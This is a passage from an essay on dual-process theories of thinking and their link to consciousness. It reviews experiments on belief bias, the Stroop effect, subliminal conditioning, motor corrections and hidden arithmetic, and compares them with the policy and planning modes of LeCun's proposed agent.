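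Their critics had read the tables that way. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, two psychologists who think that intuition and deliberation both follow rules and don't need separate explanations, calculated that six of the usual contrasts allow 64 combinations (2⁶). If the features always went together, only two of the 64 would occur. Evans and Stanovich reply that nobody had predicted anything so strict, and that few theories in psychology could pass such a test.

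They also describe evidence for two types that doesn't depend on asking people what they were conscious of. In one set of experiments, 71% of people accepted this invalid argument: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form which concluded that some millionaires are not rich people. People accept a bad argument more readily when its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias. When they have to answer quickly or hold something else in memory, their logical accuracy falls and they rely more on what they already believe, as if one process had lost influence to another. If these conditions only made the task harder, one would expect more guessing instead.

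Some of the evidence does support a connection with consciousness. In a puzzle called the selection task, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. People have to choose the cards that could show whether the rule is true. The right choice is A and 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but only about one person in ten makes it. Most choose A alone or A and 3, the cards that the rule mentions. Evans and Stanovich report that most people who get a reasoning problem right can explain how they did it. The two researchers know of nobody who has explained a wrong answer by saying that they picked what the rule mentioned or what they already believed. People who choose the cards mentioned in the rule defend their choice by appealing to the logic of the task.

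This fits the pairing quite well, at least as a tendency. People seem to have access to the steps of their reasoning when they work the answer out, but not to the bias that leads them to a wrong one. However, they explain their answers afterwards, and someone who can invent a logical justification for a wrong answer could presumably invent one for a right answer too.

### Awareness, intention, efficiency and control

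John Bargh, a social psychologist, had attacked the problem from the other side in the 1990s by taking automaticity apart. He separated four questions that people tend to run together:

- **Awareness:** does the person know about the process or its influence on them?
- **Intention:** did they mean to start it?
- **Efficiency:** does it need so little attention that they can do something else at the same time?
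- **Control:** can they stop or change it once it is under way?

A perfectly automatic process would be efficient but lack awareness, intention and control. These four features can combine in 16 ways, and everyday cases don't look much like the perfectly automatic one. A practised driver who brakes at a red light while chatting does so efficiently, but she also sees the light, wants to stop and could lift her foot if the car behind were coming too fast.

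In 2018, Bargh and David Melnikoff published an article attacking the practice of dividing mental processes into two types. They restate the argument in *The Insidious Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018), writing that nobody has ever shown that the four features correlate with one another. They think there are good reasons to assume that the features are completely uncorrelated, and that some are not even coherent. They conclude that psychologists should abandon the division.

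*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes one of their examples, the bat-and-ball problem. The answer "ten cents" comes to mind whether people want it to or not, so it is uncontrollable. But it is also intentional, in the sense that nobody thinks of ten cents unless they are trying to solve the problem. If so, this famous example of System 1 thinking combines a System 1 feature, being uncontrollable, with a System 2 feature, being intentional.

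An example like this shows that one feature can occur without the other, but not how often that happens. Even if nobody has shown a correlation, there may still be one. Settling this would require measuring all four features across a representative sample of mental processes, and it is hard to say what such a sample would be. For example, it is unclear whether braking at a red light counts as one process or a dozen.

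Five defenders of dual-process theory, including Pennycook, De Neys, Evans and Stanovich, replied to Melnikoff and Bargh the same year in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018). They make little attempt to show that the features cluster. They say that a dual-process theory can rest on a single contrast and doesn't need the others to match it. They argue that Melnikoff and Bargh attacked assumptions that current theorists had already rejected.

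Melnikoff and Bargh answered that hardly any other supporters of dual-process theory seemed to have heard of this rejection. They also pointed out that Wim De Neys, one of their five opponents, had co-written a 2017 article in which Type 1 processing "operates unconsciously" and Type 2 processing "operates consciously". This criticism is fair, and it shows how easily people bring consciousness back into their descriptions of the two types, even when they would leave it out of a definition.

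Their other objection, that a theory built on one feature that correlates with nothing else could make no predictions, is less convincing. A theory that defines Type 2 by its use of working memory can predict, without assuming anything about consciousness, that a memory load will increase belief bias, and experiments have found that it does.

The pairing of planning with consciousness has weak support whichever side is right. Melnikoff and Bargh deny that awareness goes with the other features at all. Evans and Stanovich think it usually does, but they don't treat it as a rule for inferring consciousness from deliberation.

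### When intuition gets there first

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, also questions the assumption in most theories that intuition cannot produce certain answers, so a person who gives one of them must have deliberated. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, people who answer that the ball costs five cents are supposed to have thought of ten cents first and then corrected themselves.

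To test this, researchers ask people to answer twice. People must give the first answer immediately, often while memorising something, but can think as long as they like about the second. With the bat and ball and similar problems, people whose final answer is right have often given the right answer the first time. This also counts against the claim that "ten cents" is the only answer that ever comes to mind first. Researchers have found the same pattern with moral dilemmas.

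Forcing people to rely on intuition makes them somewhat worse at reasoning. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, which De Neys cites, accuracy on a range of reasoning problems dropped from 62% to 52%. Many people still got the answers right, but De Neys acknowledges that nobody can completely rule out a little quick deliberation, because the theories don't say how many seconds of thought count as deliberating.

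Even people who answer wrongly seem to pick up some of the logic. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble, and can draw from a small tray with one red marble in ten or a large tray with nine in a hundred. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although the small one gives better odds. On problems like this, people who answer wrongly tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do when the tray with more red marbles also gives better odds, as it would if the large tray had eleven. The effect persists when a second task interferes with deliberation, so their doubt apparently comes from a calculation they didn't make deliberately.

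Either kind of process can produce the same answer, so a clever answer doesn't show that someone deliberated, let alone that they were conscious of the steps. Similarly, nobody watching the cart in the last section could tell whether a compiled policy or a planner was controlling it.

De Neys also finds that psychology, like LeCun's design, lacks a workable rule for switching between the two ways of thinking. On the usual account, System 2 starts when it detects a conflict between an intuitive answer and a better one. But to detect this conflict, System 2 would already have to be running and to have found the better answer. Adding a third system to compare the answers doesn't help, because it would also need System 2's answer first. Running both systems all the time would avoid the problem, but then intuition wouldn't save the effort it is supposed to save.

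### The debate in 2026

In a newer proposal, deliberation starts only when a monitor detects a conflict between intuitions. This avoids the circle because the monitor can work before any deliberation begins, so the decision to stop and think need not itself be deliberate. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, describe the proposal as a hybrid of the older models. Something similar might work in LeCun's agent if an engineer trained two policies for the same task and had the agent plan only when their outputs differed, though LeCun doesn't suggest this.

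A September 2026 review by two psychiatrists, Türkoğlu and Demir, shows how unsettled the field still is. They open with the traditional contrast between fast, automatic, unconscious processes and slow, controlled, conscious ones, but caution that these are broad tendencies and that definitions vary. By their account, Evans responded to criticism by changing the main criterion from consciousness to working memory. Many researchers have also stopped thinking of the types as two parallel systems. In one version of the newer view, Type 2 thinking consists of Type 1 processes that a person uses consciously and repeatedly, for instance by mentally rehearsing an action and reacting to the imagined result. This version still links deliberation to consciousness, but it also means that deliberation uses the same processes as intuition.

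They list two complaints that still lack an agreed answer. One is that the features attributed to each type don't reliably occur together. The other is that "Type 1" and "Type 2" may only be new names for what psychologists want to explain. For example, saying that a person answered quickly because they used Type 1 processing explains nothing if Type 1 processing is identified by its quick answers.

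Güss and Powell (2026) still count dual-process theory among the most influential in cognitive psychology. They describe one kind of thinking as fast, intuitive and effortless and the other as slow, deliberate and effortful, and do not include consciousness in the description.

### What carries over to LeCun's modes

LeCun has one advantage over the psychologists, because he defines his modes by what the agent computes and doesn't have to infer them from behaviour. He therefore can't be accused of just renaming fast and slow answers, but this doesn't settle how much of the psychology applies to his modes.

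| In people | In LeCun's agent | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 simulates possible actions and keeps them apart from reality | Mode 2 predicts states that have not happened | Yes |
| Type 2 is slow and has little capacity | Mode 2 runs the agent's only world model engine many times | Yes, given his design |
| Practice can make a deliberate skill automatic | Training can compile plans into a policy | Roughly |
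| Type 1 does not wait for high-level control | The configurator adjusts the policy in Mode 1 | Partly |
| Type 1 does not need working memory | A Mode 1 policy may consult the short-term memory | Partly |
| Type 2 is typically conscious | Neither mode's definition mentions consciousness | Unknown |

Mental simulation is the closest match, since it helps to define both Type 2 processing and Mode 2. Mode 1 matches less well, because LeCun's policy depends on a configurator to prepare it for the task. The policy's use of memory may matter less, since looking up a stored action could be much simpler than holding several ideas in mind and rearranging them.

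One recent theory would even class much of Mode 2 as Type 1 processing. Türkoğlu and Demir report a proposal that Type 1 processing comes from mechanisms that constantly predict what will happen as the body interacts with the world, while Type 2 processing works with symbols and rules. LeCun's world model makes predictions with lists of numbers instead of symbols. On this theory, an agent could plan in Mode 2 without doing anything that resembles human Type 2 processing.

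Consciousness is the hardest feature to carry over from people to machines because psychologists treat it, at most, as something that usually accompanies deliberation in people. That correlation need not hold in machines, just as birds that fly have feathers but aeroplanes don't. To apply it to a machine, one would need to know what produces the correlation in humans.

Working memory is a plausible explanation for why people are conscious of their deliberations, and it is also where psychologists come closest to workspace theory. If the explanation is that deliberating uses a small store whose contents people are aware of, it would apply to a machine only if the machine had a similar store. Searching for a plan that scores well on an objective doesn't require one. The planner that moved cups with a robot arm compared hundreds of candidate actions at a time, far more than anyone could hold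 in mind.

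## Can an automatic response be conscious?

A single automatic response to something a person is conscious of would disprove the claim that everything automatic is unconscious. Braking at a red light is a possible example, though one could argue that the driver still decides to brake. A clearer example is a response that people make automatically even while trying hard not to.

### Reading without meaning to

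In 1935, the psychologist John Ridley Stroop found that students took about 63 seconds on average to name the colours of 100 squares. When he replaced the squares with words for other colours, such as "red" in blue ink, naming the ink colours took about 110 seconds. Reading such words aloud took students only about two seconds longer than reading them in black ink. Practised readers apparently read the word whether they want to or not, and then have to hold back the wrong answer. Workspace theorists have tried to model this effort.

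Reading the word counts as automatic by at least two of Bargh's tests, because people don't intend it and can't easily stop it. But they see the word and could repeat it to the experimenter, so it is access-conscious. People who try the task usually also notice that the word interferes with it, so they know something about the word's influence on them.

In the bat-and-ball problem, people are conscious of the question and of "ten cents" when it comes to mind, but they usually can't say how they got from one to the other. The problem therefore supports only the weaker version of the claim, which is about the process alone.

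### Conscious contents, automatic processes

Shea and Frith developed their taxonomy from a puzzle about what consciousness is good for. Some experiments suggest that it hinders performance, since skilled people can do worse when they attend to their own movements. Others suggest that people need it, since they make more reasoning mistakes when they are rushed or thinking about something else.

They solve this by calling only representations conscious and only processes automatic or deliberate. In the bat-and-ball problem, the question and the answer are representations, and the process is whatever leads from one to the other. An automatic process can therefore start with one conscious representation and end with another. They use "conscious" in both of Block's senses at once, but their examples mostly concern access consciousness.

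| | Type 0 | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | Unconscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Process | Automatic | Automatic | Deliberate |
| Effect of a second task | Small | Small | Large |
| Information it can use | A narrow, familiar range | A wide range | A wide range |
| Main weakness | Misses relevant facts from elsewhere | Relies on rules of thumb that can misfire | Slow, and usually one step at a time |
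| Example | Correcting a reach in mid-movement | "Ten cents" | Working out "five cents" |

With enough practice, Type 0 processing can be close to perfect at a narrow task, and more information may only slow it down. For instance, people quickly correct a reach when the target moves, but the mechanism that does this ignores a change in the target's colour, even when the colour matters. Type 1 processing can use more kinds of information, but people then have too much to take into account, so they fall back on rules of thumb. Type 2 processing can sometimes correct the resulting mistakes if there is time.

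On this account, most textbook examples of "unconscious" automatic thinking are Type 1. Psychologists called them unconscious because people could not report the process.

Nick Byrd, one of three philosophers who wrote commentaries on the paper, develops the idea that success depends on familiarity. He uses it to explain why some answers to puzzles like the bat and ball don't fit the usual account, in which deliberation corrects a wrong intuition. A teacher who has marked hundreds of such puzzles might immediately see that the ball costs five cents. This would fit De Neys's evidence that people often get the right answer on their first, hurried attempt.

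### Easier, but not otherwise impossible

Shea and Frith think researchers have often made the mistake of looking for a task that people can do only with conscious representations. They point out that for almost every task proposed, someone has published plausible evidence that people can do it unconsciously, though awareness is so hard to measure that some researchers doubt all such evidence.

According to one proposal, consciousness makes a range of tasks easier but is not strictly necessary for any of them. It would work like arranging books by subject and author, which makes many different searches quicker, although one can still find any book on a disordered shelf by checking every spine. If this is right, finding a task that people can do without consciousness would not show that consciousness has no function. Nor would good performance at a task prove that the person was conscious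 of the relevant information.

Shea and Frith think that consciousness mainly helps people combine information they have rarely combined before. In one experiment they cite, people heard sequences of speech sounds, such as four a's and a B. The brains of sleeping people still registered the B as different from the sounds just before it, but only conscious people noticed that the whole sequence kept repeating. In another study, people could combine hidden sights and sounds, but only after training on similar visible and audible ones. The training study seems the better evidence, because sleep changes a great deal besides consciousness. It also fits the bookshelf comparison, since conscious experience made a later unconscious task possible.

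Berger, in *Commentary on “Dual-Process Theories and Consciousness”*, doubts that consciousness helps even this much. In one experiment he challenges, people are shown a word such as "table" and must then complete "tab" with a different word, such as "taboo". They usually can if they saw the first word, but if a mask hid it, they tend to write "table". Shea and Frith take this as a sign that resisting the automatic answer depends on a conscious representation of the word.

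Berger replies that people who don't know they have seen a word have no reason to form an intention to avoid it. He thinks they could probably avoid it too if the experimenter warned them that the first word to come to mind might be a hidden one. The prediction is reasonable, but people following that advice would have to reject every first thought, including the harmless ones, while someone who knows they saw "table" needs to reject only "table". That selectivity seems to be just the sort of help that Shea and Frith had in mind.

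Berger has a stronger objection to another of Shea and Frith's examples. They report that people stop using information about the right half of a screen once they have decided that something is on the left half. They treat this as an effect of conscious representation, which simplifies what it represents. Berger points out that the decision may simply draw attention to the left, and there is evidence that attention can work without consciousness. He also cites newer experiments that conflict with Shea and Frith's claim that context affects the meaning of an ambiguous word only when people see the word consciously.

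### The fourth cell

Shea and Frith put a question mark in the cell for deliberate processing of unconscious representations. They suspect that the cell is empty and consider two possible reasons.

One possibility is that deliberate reasoning has no senses of its own and has to use whatever the rest of the mind makes widely available. Conscious contents are much easier to access, so it rarely uses anything else, though it could. The other is that deliberation is a series of automatic steps linked by conscious results, which would make unconscious deliberation impossible. Although each step would be automatic, a second task would still interfere with deliberation because people can be conscious of only a little at a time.

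In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Shea and Frith*, Elizabeth Schechter asked whether Type 2 differs from Type 1 on this view because it has intermediate results or because people are conscious of those results. Shea answered that, if deliberation is a chain of conscious results, the minimal difference is that people are conscious of them. He conceded that this answer would not work if the fourth cell contained anything.

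Schechter's question raises the problem that if conscious intermediate results are what make a process deliberate, the fourth cell is empty by definition and no experiment can show anything about it. Shea said he and Frith had tried not to commit to a definition of "deliberate", except that it should not rest on consciousness alone. They therefore rely heavily on the second-task test. Another participant, Daniel Burnston, suggested a continuum from simple associations to long, controlled chains of thought. Shea agreed that the difference could come in degrees, and said an empty fourth cell would make Types 0, 1 and 2 look more like a hierarchy than a grid.

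Berger thinks the cell may not be empty. He calls its possible contents "type-0.5" cognition and cites experiments by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis on choosing between products with many good and bad features. Some participants think about the choice for several minutes, while others read the same information and then do an unrelated task before choosing. The distracted group often chooses as well as the other group, and sometimes better. Berger suggests that the distracted participants deliberated unconsciously.

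The participants had consciously read about the products, so these experiments don't quite fit the cell, and Berger suggests labelling them "type-1.5". Shea and Frith replied that conscious thought may do worse because it discards information. Berger answered that this can't be the whole explanation, because distracted participants often do at least as well as people who choose immediately. Something useful apparently happens during the distraction, but it could be automatic. Both sides agree that the crucial question is how a second task affects the choice, and Berger knew of no study using a distraction similar enough to the choice to interfere with it. Several attempts to reproduce the advantage of distraction have also failed. Berger points out that his argument requires only that unconscious deliberation occurs, even if it brings no advantage. But without the advantage, the participants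 may just have remembered a first impression.

His other main example is a 2011 experiment by David Soto and colleagues, in which people seemed to hold a masked pattern in working memory. Soto later joined a replication at several laboratories. Vadillo, Soto and colleagues write in *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* that decisive demonstrations of unconscious working memory are lacking. Even a successful one would show only that people can store a pattern unconsciously for a few seconds, not that they can weigh options unconsciously.

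Berger also suggests why examples of unconscious deliberation are so rare. Experimenters usually make a stimulus unconscious by flashing it briefly and masking it, which also weakens the signal. Perhaps the brain reserves deliberation for strong signals. If so, unconscious deliberation might seem rare mainly because of how researchers study the unconscious.

### Do experts think about what they are doing?

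The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that skilled everyday action, such as walking or driving, is "mindless", meaning that it does not involve reasoning. Neemeh partly agrees, classing such action as mainly Type 1, but thinks Type 2 processing contributes to expert performance.

In a well-known 2002 experiment, the psychologist Sian Beilock and colleagues had footballers dribble a ball around cones while either listening for a particular word or keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Experienced players using their better foot were slower when they attended to the foot. Novices, and experienced players using their weaker foot, were slower when they listened for the word. Attention to technique seems to help while people are learning a movement and to interfere once they have mastered it.

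Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, disputes the wider conclusion that experts do best when they don't think. In her 2016 book *Thought in Action*, she argues that experts often think about what they are doing, and that this can help them. She objects that laboratory tasks direct attention to things experts would not normally monitor. For example, a footballer in a match probably doesn't think about which side of the foot touched the ball last.

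Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed a compromise the same year. On their account, automatic processes control the details of a movement while conscious thought adjusts it to the situation and the goal. For example, an experienced driver on an icy road might think about how early to brake but leave the pressure on the pedal to habit. This account can fit Beilock's results, because her task drew the players' attention to details they no longer needed to control consciously.

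The disagreement is about whether experts deliberate. Even Beilock's experiment gives no reason to think the players were unconscious of the ball or the cones. In *Flow and intuition*, Kotler, Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case, the absorbed state that athletes and musicians call flow. People in flow act without working out what to do, and they lose the state if they start to reflect on how they are acting. Yet they attend intensely to the task. A rock climber quoted in the paper says the right move "just happens" but also that "you're more concentrated". Kotler and colleagues therefore class flow as Type 1, an automatic process with conscious inputs and outputs. They suggest that consciousness lets a violinist combine the sight of the conductor, the feel of the string and the sound of the melody.

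Their paper offers a theory, and the climber's description is a memory of an unusual state, so neither can establish exactly what people are conscious of in flow. If Montero is right, some expert performance is also less automatic than it looks. That makes the Stroop effect a better counterexample, since nobody deliberately reads a word to make the task harder.

### Learning from cues that people can't see

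The examples so far show only that some automatic responses have conscious inputs. Simple reactions might still work just as well without conscious inputs, and for a time there was good evidence that people could even learn reactions to things they never consciously saw.

In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), Pessiglione, Petrovic, Frith and colleagues had 20 people play a gambling game in a brain scanner. On each trial, a symbol flashed for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masking patterns. The player then chose whether to take a risk or play safe. Depending on the symbol, taking the risk won a pound, lost a pound or did nothing. Players could see the outcome but not the symbol, so the experimenters told them to follow their intuition.

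By the end, players made the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They won £7.50 on average. They also preferred the winning symbols when they later saw them unmasked, although they said they had never seen them before. In a separate test, they judged whether two masked symbols were the same or different, and got 48% right, no better than chance.

The experimenters modelled the learning with an algorithm called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate of what the risky choice is worth for each symbol and corrects it after each outcome:

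`new value = old value + rate × (outcome - old value)`

If the value starts at 0 and the rate is 0.1, winning a pound raises the value to 0.1. A second win raises it to 0.19, a smaller rise because the second pound was slightly less surprising. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward, followed the model's values and errors. This looked like a very good example of Type 0 processing. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found learning from hidden cues, but only when people attended to the place where the cue appeared.

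In the 2008 experiment, two people who could describe parts of the symbols had also won unusually large amounts, which is a little worrying. The experimenters excluded them and found no significant link among the remaining 20 between winnings and the ability to tell masked symbols apart. But the correlation was 0.26, and a real link of that size could easily go undetected with so few people.

The psychologist Lina Skora and her colleagues then tried to repeat the result, using a plan they had registered in advance (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2020, *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*). FORRT's catalogue of replications (*Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*) lists the attempt as failed and quotes its finding of "evidence for absence of unconscious learning".

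In later experiments, Skora's group checked awareness after every choice by asking participants whether the hidden symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer, even a hunch. If participants were right and had some confidence, the researchers counted the trial as aware and excluded it from the analysis of unconscious learning. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (2022), Skora, Livermore and colleagues also recorded participants' heartbeats, because the heart normally slows more after a loss than after a win, and this difference could reveal learning too weak to affect choices. When participants were aware of the symbol, the gap between heartbeats just after the result was about 23 milliseconds longer for losses than for wins. When they were unaware of it, the difference was about one millisecond, and their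 choices were no better than chance.

But choices on the aware trials did not show reliable learning either, perhaps because there were too few such trials. The comparison between heartbeats is therefore more convincing than the comparison between choices. The delay of about two seconds between symbol and result might have made unconscious learning harder, although Skora and colleagues had failed to find it with shorter delays too.

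*Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) compared how well people told winning symbols from losing ones when the symbols were visible and when they were hidden. People scored 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with hidden ones, where 0 is chance. When those who had learned from visible symbols played on with the same symbols hidden behind masks, they could no longer respond correctly.

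Perhaps they had not practised enough for the response to become automatic. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) tested this with 400 training trials, in which people had 600 milliseconds to take or pass up an ice cream linked to a symbol. The experimenters then changed which ice creams were worth having, so the practised response was now wrong for half the symbols. When the symbols were visible, people made more mistakes if the right response went against the habit, much like the compiled policy that keeps taking the cart to 2 after the goal has moved to 5. When masks hid the symbols, the 75 people in the analysis performed no better than chance and did not favour their habitual responses.

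Unseen cues may still influence choices in a less specific way. Garofalo, Sagliano and colleagues (2020), in *Subliminal determinants of cue-guided choice*, found that hidden cues people had learned to associate with a reward biased them towards similar rewards in general. Visible cues also biased them towards the particular reward paired with the cue. Hidden cues could have this general effect even if people couldn't pick the right response to each symbol.

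On balance, the evidence counts against learning specific responses from unseen cues. It doesn't quite show that awareness itself makes the difference. As Berger points out, a mask that prevents awareness also weakens the signal, and the weak signal might be what prevents learning. Skora and colleagues answer that earlier experiments found simpler unconscious learning, such as linking two stimuli, with symbols about as faint as theirs. An hour in a laboratory is also very little practice compared with ten years of driving. And a masked symbol is a weak signal, while a red light that a driver fails to notice because she is thinking about dinner is a strong signal she isn't attending to.

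If Skora and colleagues are right, Shea and Frith are left with only one of their two main examples of Type 0 processing, rapid corrections of movement. There would also be stronger evidence against the claim that everything automatic is unconscious than the Stroop effect alone provides, because many learned reactions would need a conscious cue, both when people acquire them and when they use them. Our practised driver, for example, would brake out of habit only if she were aware of the red light.

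### What a one-pass policy leaves open

In Mode 1, an agent acts by computing `a[0] = A(s[0])`. This equation describes an automatic process but doesn't specify which other parts of the agent receive the state `s[0]`.

Suppose two agents control identical carts with the same policy, `A(s) = 2 - s`. In the first agent, only the policy receives the cart's position. In the second, the position also goes to a memory, a planner and a module that can answer questions about where the cart is. Both agents are in Mode 1, and when the cart is at 0.5, both move it by 1.5. The state in the first agent resembles the unconscious representations of Type 0, while the state in the second is closer to Type 1, at least in terms of access, because other parts of the agent can reason from it and report it.

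LeCun's agent is more like the second cart. While the policy acts, the short-term memory can store the perceived state, the cost module can evaluate it, and the world model can use it to predict what happens next. That may not be enough for access consciousness, since Shea and Frith would want the state to be available for reasoning and report. But acting in one pass doesn't prevent the other modules from using the state.

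The results with hidden symbols don't carry over to such an agent. Q-learning needs only a cue, an action and an outcome, and it can run in a program where no other part could use the cue. An engineer could also train a policy on a state that no other module receives. If people can't learn reactions this way, the reason must be how human brains handle the information, since the learning rule doesn't require awareness. To find out whether a machine's reaction is more like Type 0 or Type 1, one would have to trace which modules receive its state, because the two carts move identically.

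## Can planning go on without consciousness?

Refuting the claim that all deliberate processing is conscious would require finding people who weigh options, or work through a problem in steps, without being able to report what they are working on. Psychologists have mostly looked for this by hiding sums, digits and patterns from volunteers and checking whether the volunteers used them anyway. Some of these experiments became famous, but few have held up. The best evidence for anything like unconscious planning comes from how people control their hand movements.

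### Corrections that people don't notice

A quick reach lasts a few tenths of a second, and signals from the eyes and muscles take about a tenth of a second to affect it. A brain that relied on these signals alone would always be steering by where the hand used to be. Most researchers who study movement think the brain compensates for the delay with a forward model, which predicts the body's next position from an estimate of its current position and a copy of the command being sent to the muscles. LeCun's agent makes the same kind of prediction with `s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])`.

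In the late 1990s, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith found evidence of these predictions by studying why people can't tickle themselves. Their volunteers moved a robot with one hand, and the robot stroked the palm of the other. The touch felt only mildly ticklish when the robot copied the movement at once, but more ticklish when the robot was a fraction of a second late, presumably because the touch no longer matched the prediction. The volunteers weren't aware of making the prediction.

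Moving the target during a reach shows how the hand responds to new information. In 1986, Melvyn Goodale and his colleagues had people point at a light, and shifted the light slightly while their eyes were still jumping towards it. People see poorly during these jumps, so they didn't notice the shift. They couldn't see their hands, yet their hands went to the new position. *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013) reviews later experiments with this design, called the double-step paradigm.

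Pisella and her colleagues (2000) tested whether people could suppress such corrections. Volunteers pointed quickly at a green dot on a screen, and in one in five trials the dot jumped sideways just as the finger started moving. One group had to follow the dot, and another had to stop the movement at once. The second group still touched the dot's new position in 9% of the trials with a jump. They realised their mistake straight away and found it very frustrating.

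These unwanted corrections happened in movements that lasted between about 200 and 300 milliseconds. In movements shorter than 240 milliseconds, the two groups corrected equally often, so the instruction made no difference. The longer the movement lasted beyond that, the better people could follow the instruction. Pisella calls the mechanism an "automatic pilot".

The automatic pilot uses very little of what people can see. In a second experiment, a green dot and a red dot on the screen swapped colours as people began to move their finger. This moved the green target exactly as far as before, but the people who had to stop made no unwanted corrections. Those who had to follow the green dot could do so only slowly.

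Pisella also tested I.G., a 29-year-old woman whose stroke had damaged the posterior parietal cortex on both sides of her brain. I.G. saw the jumps, could describe them, and stopped as quickly as anyone else. But she never corrected her reach when she was supposed to stop, and she was usually slow to follow the dot when she had to. Healthy volunteers said that redirecting the hand took less concentration than stopping it, but I.G. found stopping easier, because to redirect her hand she first had to "work out the direction of the target jump". She seems to have lost the automatic correction and replaced it with a deliberate one.

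The volunteers in these experiments could see the dot jump, so the results show only that the correction can happen against a person's intention. Goodale's experiment shows that it can also happen without awareness of the jump.

People can sometimes reach accurately for something while consciously misjudging where it is. A hollow mask of a face looks like an ordinary face that sticks out, so in an experiment that Shea and Frith describe, people misjudged the position of a small target on such a mask. When they reached for the target quickly, their hands went to the correct distance. They were conscious of the target, but the position they consciously perceived can't have guided their hands.

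People can also fail to notice corrections they make to their own movements. In 1998, Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod had people draw a straight line to a target on a tablet. The experimenters hid the hand and showed only the line, which a computer turned to one side by up to 10 degrees. People compensated by moving their hands towards the other side, so that the visible line reached the target. But when the experimenters asked which way the hand had gone, most people indicated something close to the line they had seen. They knew their goal and knew that they were moving, but not that they were compensating.

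### How much of Mode 2 is this?

The control of reaching shares some features with Mode 2. It seems to use a learned model that predicts the results of actions, and it reduces something like a cost, the distance between the hand and the target. People are not conscious of these predictions, and in Goodale's experiment they were not conscious of the change that the hand responded to. These results challenge the view that running a world model requires consciousness.

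But the model predicts only a fraction of a second ahead, and the automatic pilot responds to a target's position but not its colour. The automatic pilot also can't set its own goal, and the goal it has is hard to change. Pisella's volunteers wanted to stop, but their hands still moved towards the dot.

A 2006 experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer shows this last limitation even better. They made a cursor move 45 degrees away from the direction of the hand, and told people to compensate by aiming at a neighbouring target 45 degrees to the other side. This worked perfectly at first, but people's errors gradually grew with practice. The cursor was still landing away from the place they aimed at, and their motor system kept adapting to that difference even though they were hitting the intended target. This unconscious learning continued to serve the old goal of moving the cursor to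 where they aimed, although they had consciously adopted a new one.

Motor control also shows no sign of a search. The brain may use its forward model only to estimate where the hand is now, and then feed that estimate to a practised policy. We could write this as `a = A(hand, target)`, where a world model supplies `hand`. This would still be Mode 1, even though it relied on a prediction. So although motor control is good evidence for unconscious prediction, it is poor evidence for unconscious deliberation.

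### Hidden sums

Mental arithmetic comes closer to deliberation. To work out 9 − 3 − 4, most people subtract 3, keep the 6 in mind, and then subtract 4. If people could do this with a sum they had never consciously seen, that would be evidence against the claim that all deliberation is conscious.

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, reported that people can read and do arithmetic unconsciously. They used continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a still image and the other sees a rapid series of patterns. People are usually aware only of the patterns. As *Definitely maybe* explains, masking hides an image reliably but only allows a very short display, while other ways of showing each eye a different picture allow longer displays but are hard to control. Continuous flash suppression can hide a sum for up to two seconds, which ought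 to be long enough to solve it.

After the hidden sum, people saw a number and read it aloud. They read "2" slightly faster after 9 − 3 − 4 than after a sum with a different answer. The effect appeared for subtraction but not for addition, even though addition is easier. Ran Hassin, the paper's senior author, later proposed that unconscious processes can carry out every basic high-level function that conscious processes can.

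The main experiments were small (one had only 16 people), and reanalysis has weakened the result. Some numbers are quicker to read than others, and a statistical model that accounts for this only weakly favours an effect for subtraction. When the same kind of model covers both subtraction and addition, the best version includes no effect.

In Sklar's data, the distance between the hidden sum's answer and the visible number also made no clear difference, though one would expect it to if people had really worked out the answers. *Book Summary*, a digest of Dehaene's 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*, describes experiments in which people see a digit and say whether it is larger or smaller than 5. A hidden digit shown just beforehand speeds them up if it falls on the same side of 5, and it helps more the closer it is to the visible one. A hidden sum that comes to 2 should therefore have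 made "3" a bit quicker to read than "7".

Andrew Karpinski and two colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 people and first reported an effect for addition but not for subtraction, the opposite of the original result. According to Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017), Karpinski then found a mistake in the calculations, and the effect vanished when he corrected it, so he asked the journal to retract the paper. A later version, Karpinski and colleagues' *A direct replication* (2018), also reports on 94 people and finds a weak effect for subtraction. FORRT's page on *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* lists this as a successful replication, which seems generous given that the same group had earlier reported an effect for addition alone and then no effect.

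In a second study from 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller flashed a masked instruction, either "add" or "represent", followed by two masked digits such as 2 and 3. More than a second later, people responded to a visible target. Ric and Muller reported that people responded more easily to a target of 5 after 2 and 3, but only if the hidden instruction had been "add". To produce this result, people would have had to read an instruction they couldn't see, remember it, apply it to digits they couldn't see, and switch to a different instruction on the next trial. That would be a good candidate for unconscious deliberation.

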